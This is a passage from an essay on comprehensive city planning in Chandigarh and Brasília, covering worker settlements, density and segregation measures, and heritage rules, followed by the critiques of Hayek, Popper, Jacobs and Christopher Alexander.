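At first, the workers' settlements grew faster than the planned city. In 1958 the project office ordered all the residents to remove their homes. The workers' union went on strike in November 1959 to demand other sites, and the authorities, who still needed the labour, gave way. They allotted each household a plot of about 15 feet by 20, in Sector 26 or the industrial area, for 1.50 rupees a month. The authorities called these sites temporary and so felt no duty to supply basic services. Sabhlok finds that they kept clearing and moving such settlements as the city expanded.

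Sarin, who did fieldwork in these settlements and among street traders, concluded that the plan and the policies that carried it out had shut a large part of the population out of legal housing and legal work. The planners did make some provision for poorer people. Jeanneret designed houses for peons, the lowest-ranking office staff, and Jigyasu, who has studied the sector markets, describes premises for businesses at several economic levels. But government houses were only for people with government jobs, and someone who sold vegetables from a handcart could not afford even a small shop. The authorities treated the handcart traders as trespassers, then over the years licensed some of them and gave them fixed markets.

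Such concessions made the city more adaptable than its rules suggest. When the second phase reached the next group of villages, the villagers resisted, and several of the old settlements survive inside the grid, with their irregular lanes. Their cheap rooms probably meet some of the housing need that the plan did not.

Clearances have continued. On 1 May 2022 the administration demolished Colony No. 4, and newspapers reported that it had reclaimed 63 acres worth 30 billion rupees. Sabhlok says at least 50,000 people lost their homes. That would mean almost 2,000 people per hectare in mostly low buildings, which is possible but very crowded, so the true number may well be smaller. Some families from cleared settlements have received homes in resettlement colonies but are still waiting for permanent ownership.

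The best-known breach of the plan is a sculpture garden. In the late 1950s Nek Chand, a road inspector in the public works department, began to clear a patch of government forest near the Capitol, where building was prohibited. He carried in stones and debris from bulldozed villages, and made courtyards, waterfalls and hundreds of figures out of broken crockery and scrap. Few people knew about the garden until officials came across it in the 1970s. They could legally have destroyed it, but the public took Chand's side, and the administration opened it to visitors in 1976. It gave Chand a salary and a team of workers to extend the Rock Garden, which became one of the city's main attractions.

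Admirers of unplanned cities like this story, and it shows that a strict planning authority can change its mind, although the planning rules did not change to make similar projects legal. Chand also needed a good deal of luck. He occupied land that no one else wanted, he was a government employee, and his garden brought in tourists. The construction workers had built something of more practical use, but their land became valuable, and they were usually given another temporary site.

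### A crowded territory with a roomy centre

India's last completed census, in 2011, counted 1,054,686 people in the union territory of Chandigarh, about twice the half million in the plan. The territory includes villages and settlements outside the planned sectors, so the sectors themselves aren't necessarily twice as full as intended. The oldest sectors are emptier than planned. A lawyer for the owners, citing the city's current master plan, told the Supreme Court that Sectors 1 to 30 could hold 34 people per acre but had only 26.

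The district that the courts protect in Le Corbusier's name is far less dense than he thought healthy. He considered 100 to 200 people per acre acceptable in six-storey buildings. His figure and the lawyer's may count parks and public buildings differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

The territory's population grew by 17.1 per cent between 2001 and 2011, its slowest decade on record. India's total population grew at about the same rate, but its urban population grew by nearly a third. Chandigarh's wealth and good services should have made it grow faster than the average Indian town. The most likely reasons it did not are its prices, its building limits and the new towns next door.

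Residents of Chandigarh do well on the usual measures, although the rankings available here are now old. Sánchez-Cuenca (2013) reported that the city ranked first in India on the Human Development Index, third on income per head, and first for sanitation in a study by the urban development ministry. The index combines average life expectancy, schooling and income, so it does not measure the gap between people in bungalows in the north of the city and people in huts in a labour colony. India also publishes its official income figures by state and union territory, so Chandigarh, which is nearly all city, is compared with states full of villages. Many of its poorer workers live over the border in Punjab or Haryana and lower the averages there instead.

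The layout probably does not explain Chandigarh's high incomes. Three governments run offices in the city and pay steady salaries, and they would have done the same with Mayer's curved roads or no plan at all. The plan more plausibly improved sanitation, because laying sewers before houses go up is much cheaper than threading them through a standing slum. In Paris, too, the central planning of sewers was the part of the work that most clearly benefited health.

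Residents seem to like Chandigarh. Sabhlok, a severe critic of the city, says most people, including the poor, would defend it as beautiful. She argues that poor residents have absorbed the official praise until they have no other way to talk about the city. Perhaps some have, but by that reasoning any favourable answer would be evidence of indoctrination. A simpler explanation is that they have seen other Indian cities and prefer Chandigarh. People who don't own a house there can still enjoy its wide, shaded streets and many trees on the way to work. Neither Sabhlok nor the city's admirers offer a survey that covers the grid, the labour colonies and the towns across the border together.

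### The fight over apartments

Homeowners in the old sectors have gone to court over the division of houses into apartments. In 2001 the administration began to let owners split a house into apartments, usually one per floor. So many citizens objected that it repealed the rules in 2007. It tried to bring them back in the draft of its master plan for 2031, but dropped them again after public hearings.

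Developers got around this by buying a house plot, building three floors and selling shares in the whole property to three buyers. The buyer of the ground floor and basement got 50 per cent, the first-floor buyer 30 per cent and the top-floor buyer 20 per cent. A private agreement set out which floors each buyer would occupy. A residents' association sued, but in 2021 the Punjab and Haryana High Court ruled that the arrangement was lawful because the three buyers still owned one undivided building together.

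In January 2023, the Supreme Court overturned that decision with its ban, which covers Sectors 1 to 30. It ruled that the sales achieved indirectly what the rules forbade directly. The judges also limited buildings there to three floors and froze the floor area ratio (a building's total floor space divided by its plot area). They told the city's heritage committee to consider whether the old sectors could take more homes. The central government would make the final decision on any rule changes the administration then proposed.

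The court had little evidence for a ruling that fixes the shape of a city. Gavai, who wrote the judgment, quoted a BBC article that praised Chandigarh as an ideal city that had worked, and cited a magazine's cover story about floods and traffic jams in Bengaluru as a warning. That story blamed builders who had covered the lakes and canals that used to drain the rain, which has little to do with adding a third household to an existing house. Gavai was right that the administration had approved the building plans without studying the extra traffic, but the court had no estimate of that traffic either.

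One of the owners' lawyers had objected that a ban on strangers sharing a building floor by floor would still let three relatives live in three apartments on a plot where three unrelated buyers could not. Under the administration's instructions after the ruling, which the legal database Indian Kanoon reproduces, officials will consider plans for a jointly owned house only if all the owners belong to one family. Three brothers with three cars cause as much traffic as three strangers and need as many drains, so the rule makes little sense as a way to limit crowding. It is much more effective at keeping out people who can't afford a whole house.

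In May 2023 the heritage committee decided against more homes in the old sectors and against any change to the master plan, The Tribune reported. One man with a 30 per cent share of a house in Sector 15 asked the High Court to cancel the restrictions. The court refused, and said that co-owners might be allowed to sell to one another but not to outsiders, according to The Tribune's *UT may allow intra co-owner share sales in joint property*. People who had already bought a floor can therefore sell only to the neighbours upstairs or downstairs, who have little reason to offer a good price. The city's member of parliament, Manish Tewari, has since raised the continuing ban in parliament.

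By 2026 the administration was looking for room to build outside Sectors 1 to 30. In September, Amar Ujala's *चंडीगढ़ में ऊंचाई की नई उड़ान* (2026) described a scheme that would leave those sectors unchanged and put up buildings of five storeys above a parking level in several housing estates beyond Sector 30. The administration also wants to allow blocks up to 30 metres high in parts of the outskirts and to give families in the resettlement colonies permanent ownership. Both proposals need the central government's approval. Punjabi Jagran reported that the home minister was to chair a meeting on them that month, but that for the second time the meeting did not take place.

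Legal approval is slow for smaller changes too. Residents of homes built by the Chandigarh Housing Board, a public developer, have altered them to suit their needs, often without permission. In October 2026 a policy to legalise these alterations stalled again, and Punjabi Jagran reported that this affected about 62,000 families. Much of the building work is already done, so the plan's rigidity now leaves these families with legal uncertainty more than a shortage of rooms.

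## Brasília, 1956 to the present

When India's Supreme Court restricted building in the oldest part of Chandigarh, it cited Brasília as a capital that had kept its original plan. Because the Brazilian state owned all the land, Brasília's planners began with much more control than Chandigarh's, and Brasília opened within four years of the decision to build it.

Brazilian reformers had wanted to move the capital inland since the eighteenth century. The constitution of 1891 set aside 14,400 square kilometres for it in the thinly settled scrubland of the Central Plateau, and officials laid a foundation stone in 1922. In *Premises and Paradoxes*, the anthropologist James Holston (1989) attributes the delay partly to politicians' reluctance to start such a big project when a new government was more likely to ridicule and drop its predecessor's unfinished work than to complete it.

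Juscelino Kubitschek, who became president in 1956, had promised the capital in his campaign and had one five-year term to build it. He set the opening for 21 April 1960. He expected the city to bring markets to regions that lived by subsistence farming, and to speed up his programmes for highways, power stations and steel. Opponents predicted inflation and a very expensive ruin, and some asked why the government did not first help regions where people already lived. The city opened on schedule but far from finished, and the government completed its move only around 1970, under a military dictatorship.

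### A plan to mix the classes

Costa won the design competition in 1957 against 25 other entries. His former student Oscar Niemeyer designed the main public buildings, and a state company called Novacap ran the construction. Holston's *The Modernist City* calls Brasília the most complete example ever built of the doctrine that Le Corbusier and his colleagues set out in the Athens Charter.

Costa began with two roads that cross. The Monumental Axis, with four lanes in each direction, runs past the ministries to Congress. The Residential Axis has 14 lanes and curves away on both sides through the housing. Neither has traffic lights or crossroads, because drivers change direction on ramps, underpasses and cloverleaf junctions. The plan never uses the Portuguese word for street, *rua*. Banks, hotels, embassies and entertainment venues each have their own sector.

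The housing consists of superblocks called superquadras. Each contains apartment buildings of the same height and appearance, raised on columns so that people can walk through the gardens underneath. Schools, churches and shops stand between the superblocks. Costa kept pedestrians inside the superblocks and expected cars and buses to carry people everywhere else, though he later noted that the city never got the bus service he had assumed.

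Costa also expected the layout to mix social classes. He wrote that grouping the superblocks in fours would favour "the coexistence of social groups", and that the urban scheme would offset differences in living standards between superblocks. Ministers and their chauffeurs were to live side by side. The state would allocate apartments by number of dependants, so a clerk with five children could have more rooms than a childless director. In 1963 Novacap's magazine reported that identical façades were preventing class distinctions, and that residents of every rank lived like one big family.

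The planners' theory was that buildings could change people. If nobody could display rank through a house, and the children of high and low officials shared a school and a playground, the children would grow up as equals and the rest of Brazil would follow their example. Holston points out that the planners wrote about this hope as if it had already come true. They used the uniform façade as a proxy for equality, but it was a weak one because salaries and ranks at work stayed as unequal as before, and the rule about dependants helped only families whom the state had chosen to house.

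### The people who built the city

The state intended the apartments for civil servants and provided too little housing in the core for the construction workers, whom Brazilians called candangos. They lived in camps beside the building sites or in Cidade Livre, a trading settlement about 12 kilometres away. Another settlement, Vila Amauri, grew up near the Congress building in 1959 on land that the planners intended to flood. The city's artificial lake covered it about a year later. According to Caballero's *Work Without Workers* (2024), officials celebrated the candangos as modern workers but never thought of them as future residents, and ignored their claims to live in the city they had built.

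Workers and migrants occupied land anyway. Holston's *Spaces of Insurgent Citizenship* describes how officials responded to the squatter settlements, and to the political opposition that came with them, by denying people political rights, suppressing voluntary associations and rationing housing by status.

The government nevertheless made a large concession to the squatters before the capital opened, because there were so many of them. In June 1958 it founded Taguatinga, the first official satellite city, 25 kilometres from the core, and Novacap began moving families there from Cidade Livre. ArchDaily reports that officials justified the move as giving the builders their own land and more dignified housing, although they built the place in great haste. By 1960 Taguatinga had tens of thousands of residents. The candangos did somewhat better than Chandigarh's workers, who went on strike in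 1959 and won only temporary plots, but they now lived far from the jobs. Bertaud says the planners kept the satellite cities at this distance to avoid spoiling the core's monumental effect.

The government kept moving squatters outwards. In 1971 its Campaign for the Eradication of Invasions ("invasion" was the official word for a squatter settlement) moved about 82,000 people from near the core to a new satellite city north of Taguatinga, which officials named Ceilândia after the campaign's Portuguese initials. The first plan had about 17,000 plots, or nearly five people per plot. Many families had to improvise their first houses.

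*Planning for isolation* (Renninger, 2026) shows that the state planned much of Brasília's fringe as well as its core. Ceilândia, like the core, had two crossing axes, set within a barrel-shaped outline. Guará, nearer the core, began in 1967 as housing for Novacap workers. They built the first homes through collective self-help schemes, and many later sold to better-off families. Residents of the satellite cities lived far from work and for years lacked good services, and they made up for some of this by helping one another.

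Middle-class families also broke the planning rules. Because the state kept undeveloped land, the district had no ordinary market in building plots, and apartments in the core became too expensive even for many civil servants. The World (2017) reported that about a third of the people living on illegally occupied land in Brasília were middle or upper-middle class, and that many worked for the government. Paulo and Vania Moraes, who worked in the education and health ministries, could barely afford a small apartment in the core. In 2000 they bought land outside the satellite city of Sobradinho.

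Housing also replaced farmland closer to the city center. In 1989 the authorities gave hundreds of smallholders in Vicente Pires 30-year contracts to use land that supplied Brasília with vegetables. The land was worth far more for housing, and during the 1990s landholders divided their plots and sold them. Houses went up before roads and drains, and the Federal District made the area an administrative region only in 2009. So land use in Brasília could adapt to demand, but mostly for people willing to build illegally and wait for infrastructure and official recognition.

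### Life without streets

Holston began fieldwork in 1980 and interviewed residents over the next two years. James C. Scott later used the results in his own case against the city. The first generation of residents called the effects of living there *brasilite*, or "Brasília-itis". They found the identical façades monotonous and thought the sameness made neighbours anonymous instead of equal. They missed the crowds, conversation and flirtation of ordinary Brazilian streets, and felt that daily life had shrunk to going back and forth between home and work. Many also disliked sharing a superblock with people of another class, and said it caused quarrels.

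Many senior officials left the apartment blocks and built houses across the lake in a variety of historical styles, with façades that displayed what Costa's had concealed. They also joined exclusive private clubs, and the social clubs planned for each superblock failed. Costa's scheme for mixing the classes had depended on these officials, who had the most choice about where to live, staying in the housing the state had given them.

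People with less money changed what they could, beginning with the shops. Costa had put the entrances and display windows on the garden side, facing the superblocks, with a service road behind for deliveries. In the South Wing, which the state built first, shopkeepers and customers reversed this. They knew better than Costa how Brazilians shop, and they were used to shopping on streets, so they put signs and window displays on the delivery side and stacked crates on the garden side.

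The planners treated this as a mistake to avoid next time. One administrator told Holston that Novacap had lost control because it was short of money and had to contract the shops out one by one. In the North Wing, architects designed separate pavilions 30 to 50 feet apart, set back from the kerb and raised above the road, so that no continuous pavement could form. By 1981 officials were saying they should have built all of Brasília like a newer shopping centre, known locally as Babylonia, which had blank outer walls and kept its shops inside.

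*Brasilite* also had a pleasant side. Residents of the core told Holston that things worked, the working day was convenient and life was tranquil. They had escaped the congestion, crime and pollution of other Brazilian cities, and for most of them these advantages came to outweigh what they had lost. To check this against behaviour, Holston surveyed several ministries. The most senior officials often lost their posts when a minister fell and could easily have found work elsewhere, but they overwhelmingly arranged another job in the capital. Interviews in Brasília could not reach the people who had disliked it enough to leave.

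### How far people live from the centre

Holston's interviews mostly describe life in the core, while Bertaud measured how far from it the whole population lives. In a city with a working land market, people pay more for land close to jobs and therefore use less of it, so density normally falls with distance from the centre. The density gradient is the rate of this decline. To find it, Bertaud divided each city into rings one kilometre wide, calculated the number of people per hectare of built-up land in each, and fitted an exponential curve to the results.

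He also calculated a dispersion index:

ρ = Σ d(i)·w(i) / [(2/3)·√(A/π)]

where d(i) is the distance of census tract i from the centre, w(i) is that tract's share of the population, and A is the city's built-up area. The top line is the average distance from a resident's home to the centre. The bottom line is a benchmark for a city of the same size. A circle of area A has a radius of √(A/π), and people spread evenly over a circle live, on average, two-thirds of the radius from its centre. An index of 1 therefore means that residents are as far from the centre as they would be in an evenly settled circle, and a higher index means that they are farther away.

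A hypothetical city with 314 square kilometres of built-up land has the same area as a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, so its benchmark is about 6.7 kilometres. If half the residents live 3 kilometres from the centre and half live 9 kilometres away, the average distance is 6 kilometres and the index is 0.90. If planners instead house 20 per cent of residents at 3 kilometres and 80 per cent at 9, the average rises to 7.8 kilometres and the index to 1.17. Residents then live 30 per cent farther from the centre on average, although the city's area and average density are unchanged.

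The index ranged from 0.82 in Jakarta to 1.03 in Hyderabad among the eleven cities that Bertaud considers mainly market-driven. Curitiba in Brazil and Portland in Oregon, where planners had steered growth more firmly, scored somewhat higher. Brasília, Johannesburg and Moscow scored far higher than the others, and were the only three cities where density clearly rose, though unevenly, with distance from the centre.

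Brasília's residents lived on average more than three times as far from the centre as Budapest's did, although Brasília's built-up area was slightly smaller. Since Budapest is one of the market cities, with an index of at least 0.82, Brasília's index must have been about 2.5 or more. New Yorkers lived only 10 per cent closer to their centre than Brasília's residents did, in a metropolitan area nearly ten times as large. Brasília's distances were long because its people were concentrated far from the centre, not because density was low. The city was twice as dense as Berlin.

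The three outliers developed this shape in different ways. Moscow's planners put no price on land, so they saw only the expense of demolishing old buildings near the centre and put their tower blocks at the edge. In Johannesburg the apartheid government confined Black residents to distant townships while white residents bought houses on an ordinary market. Bertaud calls all three cities utopian and blames ideology, but that explanation fits Brasília less well than he suggests. He describes Costa as a Marxist, whereas Holston calls him a left-of-centre liberal and says the communist was Niemeyer, who designed the buildings. The three governments more clearly shared the power to decide where many people lived, regardless of what those people would have paid to live closer to the centre.

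These results need some caution because Bertaud's charts date from around 2000, and he gives Brasília's population as 1.5 million, a little over half of what it is now. His sample of sixteen cities is also small and hand-picked. The index is biased against green cities because Bertaud leaves large parks and undeveloped land out of the built-up area, so a wide belt of countryside between the core and a suburb lengthens the average distance without raising the benchmark. It therefore counts the distance added by Brasília's open land but not people's enjoyment of that land. The index also measures distance rather than travel time. A driver on a highway without traffic lights may cover 20 kilometres much faster than someone who has to wait for a bus.

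Comparing Brasília with other Brazilian cities avoids some of these difficulties, because they share national laws and much of their history. Dowall and Monkkonen (2007), in *Consequences of the Plano Piloto*, found that Brasília's spatial structure differed completely from that of comparable Brazilian metropolitan regions. They attribute its sprawl to its unusual origin and to restrictive policies on developing land, and conclude that this sprawl makes residents pay more for both housing and transport. This supports Bertaud's main point well. It also suggests that the later land policies caused some of the harm, since a different government could have kept Costa's core and let people build much closer to it.

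### Who meets whom

Renninger studied a question closer to Costa's own, which is whether people of different classes meet. The data came from one month of anonymous GPS records, with 27.4 million stops by about 332,000 people. Renninger estimated each person's income from where they lived, using the 2010 census, and sorted everyone into five income groups of equal size. A computer then divided the metropolis into about 219,000 small cells, most of them containing a single building and none crossing a road. For each cell with at least ten visitors, Renninger calculated

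S = (5/8)·Σ |v(q) − 1/5|

where v(q) is the share of visitors who belong to income group q. A place that draws a fifth of its visitors from each group scores 0, and a place that draws all of them from one group scores 1. If the richest group supplied 60 per cent of visitors and the other four supplied 10 per cent each, the score would be 0.5. The average cell in Brasília scored 0.498.

The scores depend on the size of the area measured. Whole districts averaged 0.282, which makes Brasília seem fairly mixed, but city blocks averaged 0.545. Small places tend to score higher by chance, because ten visitors will rarely include exactly two from each group. To check for this, Renninger reshuffled the visits 1,000 times while preserving how active each person was, how popular each place was and how far people travelled. The median cell scored 0.227 in the reshuffled data and 0.487 in the real data,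 so chance explains less than half of the real score.

The civic and commercial centres were the most mixed, with a segregation score of 0.333, followed by mid-rise areas with both homes and businesses at 0.405 and Costa's superblocks at 0.457. The rich suburbs by the lake scored 0.545 and the poorest irregular settlements 0.580, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Costa's defenders can fairly say that his superblocks are less segregated than most of what others built around them.

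But they are mixed mainly as places to visit. About half of the richest fifth of the sample live in superblocks and another eighth live by the lake, while nearly two-thirds of the poorest fifth live in dense, poor districts. In the places superblock residents visit, about 44 per cent of the other visitors belong to the richest group and only 10 per cent to the poorest. Segregation also rises across the city at weekends, most of all in the centres and the superblocks. Much of the mixing evidently happens because people from elsewhere come in to work, which differs from the shared family life that Novacap's magazine described.

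Poorer residents do most of the travelling that brings classes together. When someone from the poorest group and someone from the richest were in the same place, the poorer person had typically travelled 6.2 kilometres and the richer person 0.7 kilometres. Visitors' incomes differed about 20 per cent more between two places separated by water, open land or a similar barrier than between two places equally far apart with no barrier, so Brasília's large open spaces probably keep people apart to some extent.

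One of Renninger's figures does not fit easily with Bertaud's account. The "radius of gyration" measures how widely a person's stops are spread around their average position. Its median was 4.18 kilometres for the poorest group and 3.98 for the richest. Someone who divided their time equally between a home in Taguatinga and a job in the core would have a radius of well over 10 kilometres, so most people in the sample can't have followed that pattern. Renninger also cites a survey in which about 42 per cent of some 1.2 million commuters worked in the Plano Piloto, a very large share for one district, but most worked elsewhere. Distance to the centre therefore overstates how far a typical resident travels, though it is still a fair measure of how hard it is to reach the best jobs.

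The study's income data are weak. They were sixteen years old when it was published, and because Renninger assigned incomes by neighbourhood, a live-in housekeeper beside the lake counts as rich. Sharing a building also does not mean that people talk to each other. The most important limitation is that the study covers only Brasília, so it shows in detail how the city is segregated, but not whether it is more segregated than a Brazilian city that grew without a master plan.

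### Incomes and services

Many residents gained a great deal from the new capital. In the 1980 census, the Federal District, which contains Brasília and its satellite cities, had a larger proportion of people in the labour force than any Brazilian state. The proportion of its workers earning more than five times the minimum wage was nearly twice the national figure. To see how the poor fared, Holston compared Ceilândia, then the poorest satellite city, with Area VIII, the poorest part of São Paulo's outskirts, using figures from the late 1970s and early 1980s.

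| | Ceilândia | Area VIII, São Paulo |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with sewerage | 60% | 19% |
| Homes with a telephone | 11% | 5% |
| Homes with rubbish collection | 100% | 80% |
| Streets with lighting | 74% | 25% |

People in the capital had a saying that if you had to be poor in Brazil, it was better to be poor in Brasília. The comparison with São Paulo's poor counts in favour of planning, since Ceilândia was a planned settlement, although its residents had not chosen to move there. But at least part of the gap is due to the state's heavy spending on its new capital.

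The gains at the top were larger still. The share of workers earning more than ten times the minimum wage was double São Paulo's, and nearly all of these workers lived in the core or beside the lake. Senior officials also received houses, cars and servants with their jobs, and the servants came from the satellite cities. Holston concludes that the core's order depended considerably on keeping disorder outside it. The gap was still wide in 2010, when median income per head was about 3,500 reais in the superblocks and under 600 in the dense, poor districts, according to the census data that Renninger used.

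Figures for the core alone leave out most of the population. In the 1980s, almost three-quarters of the Federal District's people lived in satellite cities. The 2022 census counted about 2.8 million people in the district, and fewer than one in ten live in the Plano Piloto. Some of the rest live in the wealthy lake suburbs, but most people live in places that Costa did not design.

The city's effect on the rest of the country is harder to judge. When construction began, the Central Plateau had fewer than one person per square kilometre, and by the 1980s it had about four. Brazil's population grew by only about 70 per cent between 1960 and 1980, so people were clearly moving to the interior, as Kubitschek had hoped. But his government was also building highways across the region, which would have brought some of the same settlers even if the capital had been smaller and cheaper, or had never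 been built. Holston described the plateau in the 1980s as a few boom towns and farming stations in a great deal of empty land, which suggests that the capital had not yet spread much prosperity beyond its own district.

### A protected city

UNESCO put Brasília on its World Heritage List in 1987, when the city was 27 years old. Local rules based on Costa's plan already fixed the height of buildings, their distance from the road and their window displays. Costa was less strict about the city's future than some of his admirers. In a document he wrote between 1985 and 1987, he discussed what he thought the city should preserve and where it could become denser and expand.

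Heritage protection makes Brasília's dispersal harder to reverse, although it did not cause it, since Taguatinga and Ceilândia existed long before 1987. Elsewhere, owners might build taller or fill in the gaps near the main centre of employment, but in the Plano Piloto the gaps are part of what the law protects. Lago Sul, a wealthy lake suburb, also has tighter controls than many newer areas because it forms part of the view from the protected city. This lock-in has some real benefits, since residents enjoy the lawns and trees and visitors come to see a complete modernist city. As in Chandigarh, most of the burden falls on the people it keeps out.

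The city's layout would be hard to change even without the law. Bertaud expects the costs of this layout to last long after planners have abandoned the ideas behind it, because Ceilândia will still be far from the ministries.

Planners have had more success at moving jobs and shops outwards. A 1992 law created Águas Claras, between the core and the western satellite cities. Its designer, Paulo Zimbres, returned to ordinary streets and blocks that combined shops and homes, partly to provide enough passengers for a metro line. Early plans allowed up to 12 storeys, but developers built far higher. The district has many gated towers, but Renninger found some of the metropolis's most socially mixed places around its commercial centre. Such places are rare, with civic centres and mid-rise mixed areas together making up only about 4 per cent of the cells on Renninger's map. More of them could be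 built outside the protected area without changing Costa's plan.

Changing the rules inside the protected area is slower. They are now part of a preservation plan (PPCUB, its Portuguese initials) that the district adopted in 2024. In 2026 the district's planning department proposed changes to the plan and called a public hearing for 30 September. Public prosecutors objected that 33 days' notice was too little for such a complicated proposal, although the law requires only 30. A court suspended the hearing two days before it was due, partly because a general election was near and residents would have had little time to study the changes (Ocké, *Audiência para discutir mudanças no PPCUB é suspensa após pedido do MPDFT*, 2026).

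The court ordered the district to hold a new hearing after the elections, with at least 60 days' notice, and to make the full proposal available. Officials must also list every public contribution and give reasons for accepting or rejecting it, or the district will face a fine of 100,000 reais. Unlike the Indian judges in the Chandigarh case, the Brazilian court took no position on what owners should be allowed to build. Its order will delay a good revision as much as a bad one, but it gives residents a formal say in the plan. Costa could not have offered this in 1957 because the city had no residents yet.

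## The case against comprehensive planning, 1945 to 1998

Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper had already argued that plans of such scope would go wrong when Brazil's government began to build Brasília in 1956, though neither was writing about cities. Hayek was criticizing economies run by a central board, and Popper was criticizing attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. Over the next half-century, critics of city planning reached similar conclusions through different arguments. They disagreed about what the planner lacks, and each diagnosis suggests a different remedy. A planner who is short of information can collect more, and one who can't learn from results can take smaller steps, but neither remedy helps much if the residents want incompatible things.

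### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued from three premises:

1. To use resources well, people need to know the circumstances of a particular time and place, as well as general scientific rules.
2. Many different people each hold a small, incomplete piece of this knowledge, and it goes out of date as circumstances change.
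3. A central authority has to work from statistics, and whoever compiles them must lump together things that differ in quality, location and other details that may decide the matter.

Friedrich Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) concludes that people on the spot should make the decisions that depend on knowledge of local and temporary circumstances. Its examples of people with such knowledge include a shipper who fills half-empty cargo steamers and an estate agent who knows which properties are free this week.

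People on the spot also need to know how their decisions fit with everyone else's, and Hayek thought they could learn this from prices. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. Most users never learn the cause, and they don't need to. They see that tin costs more, so they use less of it or switch to a substitute. The price of the substitute then rises, and its users economise in turn.

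Land prices work this way too. The high price of Mumbai's disused mill land was evidence that somebody had a better use for it. Officials didn't need to know what that use was, but for decades they stopped the owners from acting on the price.

Hayek said the dispute was over who should plan, one authority or many separate people, not over whether to plan. He conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge. His argument is therefore weak against an engineer who calculates how wide a sewer must be, but much stronger against the French building code in Tlemcen, which was written by people who did not know how Algerian families used a house.

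The socialist economist Oskar Lange replied that a planned economy could set up internal procedures that imitate a market, and that its planners could then correct for effects that markets ignore, such as harm to third parties (summarised in DeLong 1999, *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*). Hayek doubted that planners could ever give people on the spot the incentives and freedom to use what they knew.

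Soviet experience supports Hayek on the first half of Lange's reply. In *We can work it out*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) describes how Soviet planners judged factories by the quantity of raw materials they used, so workers made everything bigger. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev complained that chandeliers had become so heavy they might fall from the ceiling. The planners used raw material as a proxy for useful output, and customers could not correct it by refusing to buy.

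The second half of Lange's reply has held up better. The price of a sewer connection in Paris, for example, did not reflect the infections it prevented among the neighbours. Prices also reflect only the wants people can pay for. The labourers who built Brasília badly needed homes near their work but could not have bid much for them. Hayek's argument is strongest for private plots and weaker for drains, streets and housing for the very poor.

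### Changes too large to learn from

Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) argues against the "Utopian engineer", who thinks rational politics must begin with a blueprint of the ideal society. Popper holds that people find out what a social change does only by trying it and discovering their mistakes. If many institutions change at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. He concludes that reformers should alter one institution at a time and start with the worst suffering, because people agree more easily about what is unbearable than about what is ideal. He had set out much of this argument in a 1940 lecture, which the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reproduces in *Karl Popper on rewrites* for programmers who want to start again from scratch.

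He adds that large reforms make mistakes harder to hear about. Rebuilding a society causes years of inconvenience, so the planners have to ignore many complaints, and they will ignore some reasonable ones too. People who have made sacrifices for the blueprint also become attached to it.

Brasília fits this description fairly well. The government changed land ownership, housing allocation, street layout and shopping all at once, so when the classes failed to mix, it was hard to tell whether the superblocks were at fault or whether any layout would have failed among people with such unequal salaries. The planners did learn from the South Wing, where shopkeepers had turned their shops round to face the service road, but they concluded that the North Wing needed buildings that would prevent this.

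Popper anticipated the defense that a new city is a small experiment within a large country. He thought an experiment in an isolated community taught little about ordinary society, and that a planner who redesigns every institution of a small place has still changed too much at once.

J. McKenzie Alexander objects that Popper offers only two choices, changing one institution at a time or changing all of society, when some problems are linked and have to be tackled together. Suppose a district scores 10 on some agreed measure of welfare. A new railway line alone would lower the score to 8, because few people live near it. New flats alone would also lower it to 8, because their residents couldn't get to work. Building both would raise it to 15. A reformer who makes one change at a time and keeps only the improvements will end up with neither, and the score will stay at 10. Biologists describe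 the same problem as a landscape of hills, where a climber who only walks uphill may end on a low peak. Alexander's historical examples are Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Both changed many institutions together, with wide public support and without planning every detail.

The drains of Paris were a linked set of this kind, because piped water, street sewers and connections inside buildings were worth much less separately than together. But the invented example is easy only because it gives the scores in advance. A real reformer who abandons a mediocre arrangement doesn't know whether the next one will be better, and Alexander accepts that Soviet planners could not get the knowledge they needed.

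He also points out a gap in Popper's reasoning. Popper says planners *cannot* have this knowledge, but his reason is that they lack experience, which they might gain. Popper himself says that mechanical engineers can plan an entire factory because they have already made their mistakes on earlier machines. By the same reasoning, a government that had built thirty new towns and studied the results should be better placed to plan a city than Costa was in 1957.

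### Streets that look untidy

In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), Jane Jacobs drew on what she saw at street level to argue that streets are safe, and their shops survive, when people use them throughout the day. She named four conditions for this. A mixture of homes, workplaces and shops brings people out at different hours. Short blocks give them a choice of routes. Old buildings have rents low enough for new and marginal businesses. Density supplies enough customers and passers-by. In her view, planners destroy these conditions when they put each use in its own zone and clear away old buildings to make the layout look orderly on a map. Jacobs concluded that visual order is a poor guide to whether a district works.

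James C. Scott, who relied heavily on Jacobs, added that planners produce uniformity even when they value variety because each exception takes administrative time and money, just as a prison would pay more to dress every inmate differently. This has been a problem in Chandigarh, where tens of thousands of families who rent or own Housing Board homes are waiting for officials to approve alterations they have already made. DeLong concludes from Jacobs that a government can provide the streets and infrastructure in which variety can develop, but should not try to specify the variety itself.

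Not everyone wants the street life that Jacobs admired. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls that he first thought she wanted to stop anyone from living somewhere quiet. He later came to appreciate her as a critic of planners who had gone too far, but he also says he loved growing up in Irvine, a planned city in California. Many residents of Brasília's core came to value its calm. Jacobs described one kind of good district, which planners were destroying, but people who can choose where to live also choose other kinds.

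Old, dense districts can also be deadly, as tuberculosis in the centre of Paris showed. This is a reason to avoid crowded rooms more than busy streets, though a district can have both.

Renninger's study of Brasília gives weak support to the first of Jacobs's conditions. Mid-rise areas with both homes and businesses were slightly less segregated than Costa's superblocks, but Renninger measured whether people of different incomes visit the same places, not whether the streets are safe or the shops make money. The businesses may also have opened in places that already drew a varied crowd.

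### Trees and semilattices

The architect Christopher Alexander, in *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), tried to state exactly what planned cities lack. If someone draws a loop on a map around each group of things that work together, such as a school and its pupils' homes, the loops form what mathematicians call a tree when any two are either nested or entirely separate. A tree can be redrawn as an organisation chart, with each small unit under a single larger one. In a semilattice, loops may also partly overlap, as long as the part they share is also a unit.

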